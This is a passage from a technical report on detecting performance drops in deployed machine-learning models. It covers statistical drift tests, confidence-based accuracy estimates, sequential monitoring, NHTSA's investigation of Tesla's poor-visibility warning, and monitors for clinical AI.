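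If this is label shift, fewer patients are ill. With 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, 90 + 180 = 270 have a shadow, which fits the new data. The classifier then makes 10 + 180 = 190 errors, so its error rate has risen to 19%.

If the change is covariate shift, patients with and without a shadow are ill at the same rates as before. Of the 270 patients with a shadow, about 49 are healthy (100/550), and of the 730 without one, about 81 are ill (50/450). That makes about 130 errors, an error rate of 13%. The same unlabelled data are therefore consistent with both a rise and a fall from the original 15%, so a method that estimates the error rate from these data alone cannot be right in both cases.

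### Tests on inputs and on uncertainty

The oldest approach compares the distribution of each input feature in the new cases with its distribution in a reference set. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If 50% of the reference patients are under 60 but only 35% of the new ones are, the gap at age 60 is 0.15. The *population stability index* divides the values into ranges, calculates (new share − reference share) × ln(new share ÷ reference share) for each range, and adds up the results.

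Neither measure takes the model into account. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is especially sensitive with large samples. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the gap must reach about 0.09 with 500 cases in each set, but only 0.006 with 100,000 in each. A gap that small may not affect accuracy.

Seldon's *Model Uncertainty*, the documentation for a drift detector, describes a test that is closer to performance:

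1. Set aside reference cases that the model was not trained on.
2. Run the model on them and record the entropy of each output.
3. Do the same for a batch of new cases.
4. Apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two sets of entropies, and raise an alarm if they differ significantly.

Another version counts cases where the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. If that count rises from 100 to 150 per 1,000 cases, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions rely on the model becoming less certain where it becomes less accurate. Because they test for any difference, they can also trigger an alarm when the model has become more certain.

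*Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (Mougan and Nielsen, 2022) presents an early monitor of this kind for models that predict numbers. The method refits the model on many random resamples of its training data. It then builds an interval around each prediction by combining the spread of the refitted models' predictions with their typical errors. The error part is the same for every input, so the interval widens only where the refitted models disagree more.

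To test the monitor, the researchers sorted each of eight public datasets by one feature, trained a model on the middle third and ran it on all the data in windows of 50 cases. They then put each monitor's signal and the model's true error on a common scale and scored how closely the signal followed the error, with lower scores meaning a closer match.

| Monitor | Linear regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
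|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, inputs | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Population stability index | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bootstrap intervals | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The bootstrap monitor did best for all of these model types except random forests, and also for a sixth type, Poisson regression. Mougan and Nielsen call the random-forest result "on par" with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but the monitor's 0.74 is clearly worse than the test's 0.50. Most of the monitor's leads are small compared with the variation between datasets. Because of the common scale, the experiment shows only whether a signal rises and falls with the error, not whether it gives the size of the error.

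A second experiment shows the weakness of input tests more clearly. Mougan and Nielsen shifted two useful features of a house-price dataset and one feature of pure noise. Both input tests flagged all three features, but an analysis of which features drove the bootstrap uncertainty singled out the two useful ones.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Engineers can also estimate the accuracy itself. If confidence were perfectly calibrated on the new data, average confidence would equal accuracy. Overconfidence spoils this estimate, and calibration on the old data often fails on new data. Garg and colleagues therefore fit a threshold:

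1. Run the model on labelled data from the original source and measure its accuracy.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these cases with confidence above it equals the accuracy.
3. Keep the threshold fixed, and estimate accuracy on new data as the share of cases above it.

Suppose a model is right on seven of ten labelled cases, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55

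A threshold of 0.75 leaves seven cases above it. The confidences on ten new, unlabelled cases are:

0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52

Five of the ten confidence scores are above the 0.75 threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Using average confidence instead gives 75%. A third method subtracts the fall in average confidence, from 0.823 to 0.749, from the original accuracy, which gives 63%. Real estimates need far more than ten cases, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The threshold method is accurate if there are as many errors above the threshold as correct answers below it, and if this is still true after the shift. The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones.

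A fourth method trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and uses the share of new cases on which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. Garg and colleagues compared all four methods on image and text classifiers, after temperature scaling on the original data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The threshold here applies to entropy instead of the highest probability.

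| Shift | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | Two networks | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or artistic images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar sub-classes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new sub-classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
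| Objects, new sub-classes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The fitted threshold did best in every row, but its errors were large when the new data contained sub-classes missing from training. An error of 18 percentage points could make a model with 60% accuracy appear to have 78%.

Later methods refine the estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, which helps when some classes are rare and allows estimates of measures other than accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the class frequencies of the training data as a reference. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate and less sensitive than average confidence to shifts in the detector's predicted classes. However, an error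 of 0.1 is large for a detector that is usually right, and the method would probably be less accurate if the true class frequencies changed.

### Models trained to disagree

Two networks trained in the same way can share mistakes, so a method called Detectron instead trains further models to match the original model's answers on the training data but disagree with it on the new cases. If they can disagree with it on many more new cases than ordinary ones, the training data do not determine the answers to the new cases, and the original model's answers there are less trustworthy.

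Detectron needs the training data and more training for each test. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a cheaper version called D3M:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that outputs a distribution over logits instead of one set of logits.
2. Take a batch of ordinary cases the model was not trained on. Draw many sets of answers from the distribution, and record the largest share of cases on which any one set differs from the model's own answers.
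3. Repeat this for many ordinary batches, and set the threshold at a high percentile of the recorded values.
4. Compute the same number for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

If the most different set of answers disagrees on 9 cases in a batch of 50, the value is 18%. If 90% of ordinary batches stay below 14%, the monitor raises an alarm because 18% is above that level.

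Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table gives the share of tests in which each method detected the shift from 10 or 50 cases, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The input test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

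| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR, 10 | CIFAR, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Input test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |

D3M is roughly as good as Detectron, although its results on the heart data varied widely between runs. All three shifts were harmful, so a monitor that reacted to any change would score well on these tests. The input test's 98% on the heart data therefore does not show that it can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

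Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on records from later six-month periods. Performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance clearly fell, and D3M and every other method detected the drop. D3M's advantage on this dataset was therefore that it raised few false alarms.

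### Testing every day

False alarms add up over repeated tests, as they do within a robot's run. If the risk is 5% per day on independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 79%. Engineers could limit the total risk to 5% by allowing 2.5% on the first day, 1.25% on the second and so on, but later tests would soon need overwhelming evidence to raise an alarm. *Confidence sequences* are more efficient. They give a range for the error rate that, with a chosen probability, contains the true value at every moment of an unlimited run.

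*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses them for streams with labels. Its test calculates an upper bound on the original error rate and a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever kind of shift occurs.

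The guarantee makes the test cautious. Suppose the model made 2% errors on 10,000 labelled cases. With a 2.5% risk of error in the bound, a standard formula puts the upper bound at

0.02 + √(ln 40 ÷ 20,000) = 0.034

With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the lower bound on the later error rate must pass 4.4%. Averaging over the whole run also delays alarms. If the error rate is 2% for 100 days and then jumps to 6%, the average takes another 34 days to pass even 3%.

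*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a module that predicts the size of the primary model's error. The method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off above which predicted errors are usually large, then tracks the share of new cases above it. The module does not have to be accurate. Tests on four tabular datasets largely removed subgroups from training and then gradually reintroduced them. The modules explained less than 30% of the variation in error but still flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually less than a quarter of the flags were wrong.

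The false-alarm guarantee now depends on the assumption that the share of cases wrongly flagged as large errors does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. But the assumption does not prevent misses. After the change in the cast guideline, a module that reads only the scan would flag the same cases as before, so the test would raise no alarm.

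A few labels remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of the stream and use a small hand-labelled sample to correct its bias. Suppose the automatic labels imply an error rate of 8% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 hand-labelled cases, they imply 9%, but the true rate is 12%. The estimate is

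8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%

This estimate is right on average no matter how poor the automatic labels are, though poor labels make it noisier. The hand-labelled cases must be a random sample of the current stream, rather than cases that a doctor happened to query. The test's guarantee then holds however long it runs, and the test can detect even the change in the cast guideline. Zhang and colleagues report earlier and more accurate detection than with existing methods on image, language-model and telecommunications tasks.

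Other sequential tests check whether new cases rank randomly among earlier ones, as conformal calibration assumes. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that these tests do not in general separate harmful from harmless shifts. The tests can also miss a harmful shift that happened before the stream began, because all the cases in the stream look alike. *WATCH* (2025) gives the earlier cases different weights. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), the resulting test adapts to mild covariate shift and quickly detects harmful shifts.

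| Method | Main assumption behind its verdict |
|---|---|
| Test on inputs | A change in the inputs changes accuracy |
| Test on uncertainty | The model becomes less certain where it becomes less accurate |
| Average confidence | Confidence is calibrated on the new data |
| Fitted threshold | The share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate |
| Disagreement of two networks | They disagree as often as one of them is wrong |
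| Models trained to disagree | Disagreement rises where accuracy falls |
| Sequential test with predicted errors | Wrong flags do not become more common, and large errors still attract flags |
| Sequential test with some labels | The labelled cases are a random sample of the stream |

### A monitor that reacts to any change

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested harmful-change detection on programs written by AI agents. An agent improves a program by running it and studying its failures, and the finished program then runs without the agent. The researchers froze each program, altered its environment in a way that left the task possible, and ran it ten times. In one alteration, divers in the arcade game Seaquest swam away from the submarine meant to rescue them. The researchers counted a failure if the program kept less than half of its original performance.

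In two program formats, the agents also had to write checks on the assumptions behind their rules. In programs written by the coding agent Codex, these checks missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 55% in the arcade game Kangaroo, and 64% in a task that adjusts the capacity of an online service. One check in Seaquest tested whether reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. Once the divers fled, the submarine never reached one, so the check never gave a result.

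Cao and colleagues compared these checks with a general monitor that learns from 20 normal runs. It records the usual ranges of simple statistics, such as how often objects move or disappear, and sets a minimum number of successes if the program can count them. It raises an alarm when a run falls outside these limits. The table covers all Codex programs, with or without their own checks.

| Task | Failures missed | False alarms on unchanged runs | Alarms on changed tasks where the program still works |
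|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 3% | 3% | 73% |
| Kangaroo | 12% | 2% | 64% |
| Online service | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| AppWorld, a daily report from several apps | 64% | 14% | 37% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0% | 68% | 100% |

The low miss rates in the first three rows came after several revisions. Two earlier versions missed 42% and 20% of failures in Seaquest, and the researchers finalized the rules before making the changes in the table. They then applied the same rules to the other tasks, where results ranged from excellent to useless.

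The false-alarm rate of 0% to 3% in those three rows applies when nothing in the environment changes. When something does change, the monitor usually raises an alarm whether or not the program fails. In Seaquest, the program failed in 295 of 1,000 combinations of program and change, and 36% of the monitor's alarms on changed games were correct. If only one change in ten caused a failure and the monitor's alarm rates stayed the same, about 13% of those alarms would be correct.

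A much simpler rule separated harm from change better. It raises an alarm when the number of successes in a run falls below half the normal average. On programs with their own checks, it missed 7% to 9% of failures in the first three tasks and raised alarms on at most 11% of changed tasks where the program still worked. But if a program can count its successes, it in effect has labels. AppWorld provides no such count, because the program cannot observe whether its report is correct.

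Unnecessary alarms are tolerable if responding to them takes little work. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments of the online service in which an alarm could call the agent back once to repair its program. Across all changed deployments, the programs kept 63% of their original task success without any calls, 74% when their own checks triggered the call and 89% with the general monitor. When each repair session was counted as a loss equal to one day's work, the monitor still produced a net gain overall, but it caused a small net loss in deployments where the program had kept working.

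The agents could also write better checks. When the instructions said that only a failed check would call the agent back, new Codex programs missed 6% of Seaquest failures instead of 69%, mainly because they checked that rescues kept happening. In AppWorld, misses fell from 95% to 0%. The new programs there compared answers that should agree, such as a filtered list from the service and the full list with the same filter applied. Three open models given the same instruction still missed 84% to 100% of their failures.

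## What monitors have caught and missed in deployed systems

Almost all the results on these monitors so far come from test sets, simulators and laboratory robots. When a product is in use, nobody labels its failures in advance, and people may ignore the monitor's alarms. Measuring a detection rate in deployment requires running the monitor alongside the product in ordinary use and finding failures without relying on the monitor's alarms.

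### Measuring a monitor in the field

A hospital could find such failures by checking some of the scans the monitor did not flag. Suppose its model reads 10,000 scans and the monitor flags 500. Radiologists check all 500 and find 100 errors. They also check 500 scans drawn at random from the other 9,500 and find 5 errors, or 1%. At that rate, the unflagged scans would contain about 95 errors, and the monitor would have caught 100 of about 195, or 51%. Because the random sample contained only 5 errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 76%.

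Incident reports can't replace this check, because they record misses but not catches. If every missed warning led to a crash, nine crashes could come from a monitor that missed nine out of ten dangerous situations (a 10% detection rate) or from one that missed nine out of 9,000 (99.9%). In practice, drivers often notice the danger themselves, so many misses go unreported too. But the reports can show that a certain kind of failure gets past the monitor, and whether the alarm was late or never came.

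### Tesla's warning about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has made the cameras unreliable and to warn the driver. This system monitors the driving software, but it checks viewing conditions rather than individual driving decisions.

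The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating this monitor since 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar and adds degradation detection through a software update |
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash in reduced visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits a report of that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins to develop an update to the detection system |
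| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, based on four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a detailed request for information |

The preliminary evaluation ended with NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary of the nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

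A late warning is of little use to a driver, and many of the alarms in the robot tests also came too late for a recovery. The conditions were also ordinary. Engineers can collect plenty of examples of fog and low sun, which they can't do for every strange object that might appear on a road. The cars no longer use radar, so the monitor presumably judges visibility from the same cameras whose reliability is in question, without an independent sensor.

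Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, which implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six. This proportion doesn't measure the detection rate of either version of the monitor, because all nine were crashes in which the existing version gave no adequate warning.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Two of the nine reports came from Tesla, and the other seven came from the media or from NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting. None was a driver complaint to NHTSA, and the agency's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which would list such complaints for the engineering analysis, is empty. A driver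 who got a late warning but avoided a crash would therefore not appear in this record.

Public databases of AI incidents have a similar gap, because a warning that prevented harm would be unlikely to qualify as an incident. The OECD's *US Regulators Probe Tesla FSD After Collisions Linked to AI System Failures* classes the case as an incident because a malfunction led to injury.

The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's opening document for it, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises concerns about both the original monitor and its updated version, and adds six recent incidents for analysis. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

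### What the regulator had to ask for

The monitor's design is not public. NHTSA's letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks Tesla how the software detects poor visibility and what confidence value triggers an alert. NHTSA also requests the numbers of true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. These counts fill the four cells of the table in the first section, and nobody outside Tesla can calculate a detection rate without them. NHTSA also asks how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust.

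In several requests, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after the area first comes into view, how long passes between first detection and the alert, and how long after the alert FSD hands over control. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 31 metres per second, so a warning two seconds before impact leaves the driver about 63 metres in which to react.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and requests any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice and respond. The change didn't alter the doubt score or threshold, so testers who counted alerts would find the same detection rate. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen may miss a silent yellow message, which could make the monitor less effective.

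A false alarm on the road can make a car brake for no reason, so NHTSA asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA also closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That decision doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for the visibility monitor, but it suggests that NHTSA currently considers missed warnings the more serious problem.

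Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends (2026) still described the investigation as ongoing, and its timeline doesn't list a closure or a recall over visibility.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla's public defence of FSD is mostly about cameras and overall crash rates. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* recounts that when the company dropped radar, Elon Musk argued that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting stops glare from degrading camera performance. Even if so, it wouldn't help when fog or dust hides the road.

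NHTSA's letter also quotes public claims that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions and "can operate in all conditions". Such claims could make the monitor less effective, because a driver who believes them has less reason to prepare to take over.

*Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (Teslarati, 2026) reports Tesla's figures for miles driven between major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag deploys. The figure is 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD on, and about 2.1 million for Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) to NHTSA cites a news investigation that found the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

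Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about the monitor because they average over all conditions. If poor visibility accounted for 1% of the miles driven with FSD, and the crash rate there were ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would rise by only 9%. A serious weakness in fog could therefore be hard to see in the overall rate.

### A brain-scan monitor on a hospital's own scans

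Hospitals are a better place to test a monitor, because radiologists can establish the right answer for every scan. Fang and colleagues tested their five-network monitor this way, but on scans their hospital had already collected, so the radiologists who read those scans for patients did not see the alarms. Still, the study tests a commercial product on one hospital's patients, and its published counts are more informative when split by the product's answer. The table counts any disagreement among the five networks as an alarm, as in the first section.

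| Product's answer | Errors | Errors with an alarm | Correct answers | Correct answers with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No bleed" | 532 | 415 (78%) | 1,544 | 697 (45%) |
| "Bleed" | 60 | 39 (65%) | 783 | 151 (19%) |

Most of the product's errors were missed bleeds. It missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test, and in 117 of those cases all five networks also found nothing.

Bleeds also appeared on 45% of the test scans, compared with 16.7% of 8,935 scans that the hospital examined in its normal work between July and November 2024. If the product and the monitor performed as well on ordinary scans as in the test, 1,000 ordinary scans would include 167 bleeds, and the product would miss about 68. The monitor would flag 53 of those, along with about 362 correct "no bleed" answers, so about one in eight of its alarms on "no bleed" answers would identify a missed bleed. The stricter rule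 that Fang and colleagues recommend would raise fewer false alarms but catch fewer missed bleeds.

The share of scans showing a bleed also varies within the hospital, from 35% of in-patient scans to 9% of out-patient and 7% of emergency scans. This affects how engineers should build the monitor as well as set its threshold. Large networks trained on all 18,370 scans generally detected errors best. But when only 5% of test scans showed a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans did better than the other combinations tested. The researchers suggest that the large networks had fit too closely to their training data, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed.

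A large hospital could realistically build such a monitor. The benefit of more training data began to level off after about 10,000 scans, and four or five networks were enough. But each new task needs its own labelled scans, and the licence for the competition data used here does not allow commercial use.

Alarms during routine work might improve diagnosis less than the study estimates, because radiologists may not correct every error that the monitor flags. A live trial would have to record what radiologists did after each alarm and establish the correct diagnosis for scans that raised no alarm.

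### Alarms in live hospital use

Researchers already run this kind of trial for models that monitor patients rather than other models. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a three-month trial of an alert in a working hospital, during which 86 of 2,625 admitted patients deteriorated. The table compares two levels of the alert with NEWS2, a standard score based on vital signs.

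| Alert | Detection rate | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | 20% | 45% |
| Red | 14% | 60% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 18% | 23% |

The amber alert detected about as many cases as the stricter NEWS2 threshold, and its alarms were right about twice as often, but it missed 80% of the deteriorations. A monitor for a model that is wrong in 3% of cases would face a similar base rate, so comparable results from a live trial would not be surprising. However, detecting a model's errors is a different task, so the amber alert's results do not measure how well such a monitor would work.

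A monitor's measured performance also depends on whether results are counted per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert had an AUROC of 0.86 when results were counted once per hospital stay, and 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When every prediction during the stay was counted, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A report on a monitor that makes repeated checks should give both kinds of figures, because staff have to deal with every alarm.

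Some clinical models include their own check on unfamiliar inputs. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes COMPOSER, a model that aims to reduce false alarms by withholding a prediction when the input is unlike its training data or is unreliable because of missing values or sensor errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, concludes from work on COMPOSER that handling uncertainty is essential for staff to keep acting on alerts. A fall in false alarms is not enough to show that the check works, because a model that often withholds predictions will raise fewer alarms of every kind. To measure the check, a hospital would need to record the withheld predictions and what happened to those patients.

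Drift has affected deployed clinical models too. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* cites a widely used sepsis model that raised more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The extra alerts probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time.

*AEGIS*, a system for overseeing medical AI (not the robot method of the same name), combines a test for changed inputs with a test of accuracy. In each of 11 rounds of assessment on archived sepsis data, it computed a drift score from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and measured the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. A drift score of 0.90 triggered an alarm, and a model that detected less than 65% of sepsis cases was to be rejected. Only the drift score can reveal a change in patients, because the fixed set can show only whether an updated model has become worse. The researchers present the results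 as a demonstration of how the oversight process behaves, not as evidence that the model is fit for patients.

### What organisations monitor

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Fang and several of the same colleagues, reports that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring. Where monitoring exists, it mostly relies on later reviews of small, hand-labelled samples. If hospitals routinely recorded alarms and errors, they could calculate detection rates without special trials. The researchers promote their own monitor in the brief, so they have an interest in reporting a lack of monitoring, but a broader literature review also suggests that few people test monitors.

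*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic studies and 36 other documents, such as technical reports, company blogs and manuals for monitoring tools. The counts below come from its lists of techniques. One study can appear in several rows.

| Technique | Studies out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, measured against correct answers | 28 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for drift in the inputs | 19 |
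| Trained model that predicts the primary model's errors | 8 |
| Score based on uncertainty or confidence | 6 |
| Second model compared with the primary one | 2 |

Most of the earlier sections cover techniques that judge single outputs without needing correct answers, but these techniques are a small part of this literature. This may be partly because the researchers wanted studies that treated monitoring as part of a running system, so they left out papers that only presented a new method for detecting drift or unusual inputs.

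Industry documents mention falling model performance as a reason for monitoring about twice as often as academic ones do (28% versus 13%), and they also mention a shortage of labels more often (8% versus 3%). Academic documents mention safety violations more often (17% versus 8%), partly because many academic studies deal with robots and vehicles. Companies therefore seem more concerned about gradual decline across many cases than about a single dangerous output.

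Only two of the 136 studies in Naveed and colleagues' review aimed to evaluate monitoring methods, and only one aimed to prevent alert fatigue. They also cite an earlier review of healthcare AI that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor performance. But their review covers published material, which may differ from what organisations do. A tool's manual may describe a drift score that no customer looks at, and a company may keep its best monitoring data private.

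The review excludes language models. The semantic entropy and probe results in the earlier section on language models come from selected sets of questions and texts, so they don't include a detection rate for a chatbot in public use. To measure that rate, an operator would also need to find the false answers that no user reported.

### What regulators ask for

Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European authorities stress the need for continued monitoring but don't specify how to detect falling performance. Many health systems also lack the equipment and expertise to monitor models routinely. Fang and colleagues note that the FDA has proposed overseeing medical AI throughout its life instead of relying mainly on tests before approval. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to go further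 and consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring after deployment.

Flexibility in the choice of monitoring method helps because a method that suits brain scans may be useless for sepsis alerts. But it also lets a hospital or vendor count a chart of input statistics as monitoring, even if nobody has checked whether the chart changes when errors increase. A rule could leave the choice of method open and still require evidence of the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates.

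Digital Trends describes the US approach to cars as watching vehicles in use, investigating incidents and requiring recalls when defects emerge. China is adding requirements that apply before sale. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision under at least some conditions. The standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires manufacturers to set up safety-assurance processes, sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and provides for tests by outside organisations. Testers can count both successful and missed warnings, which they could not do from crash reports. But the tests cover only the conditions that the testers choose, so regulators would still need data from the road.
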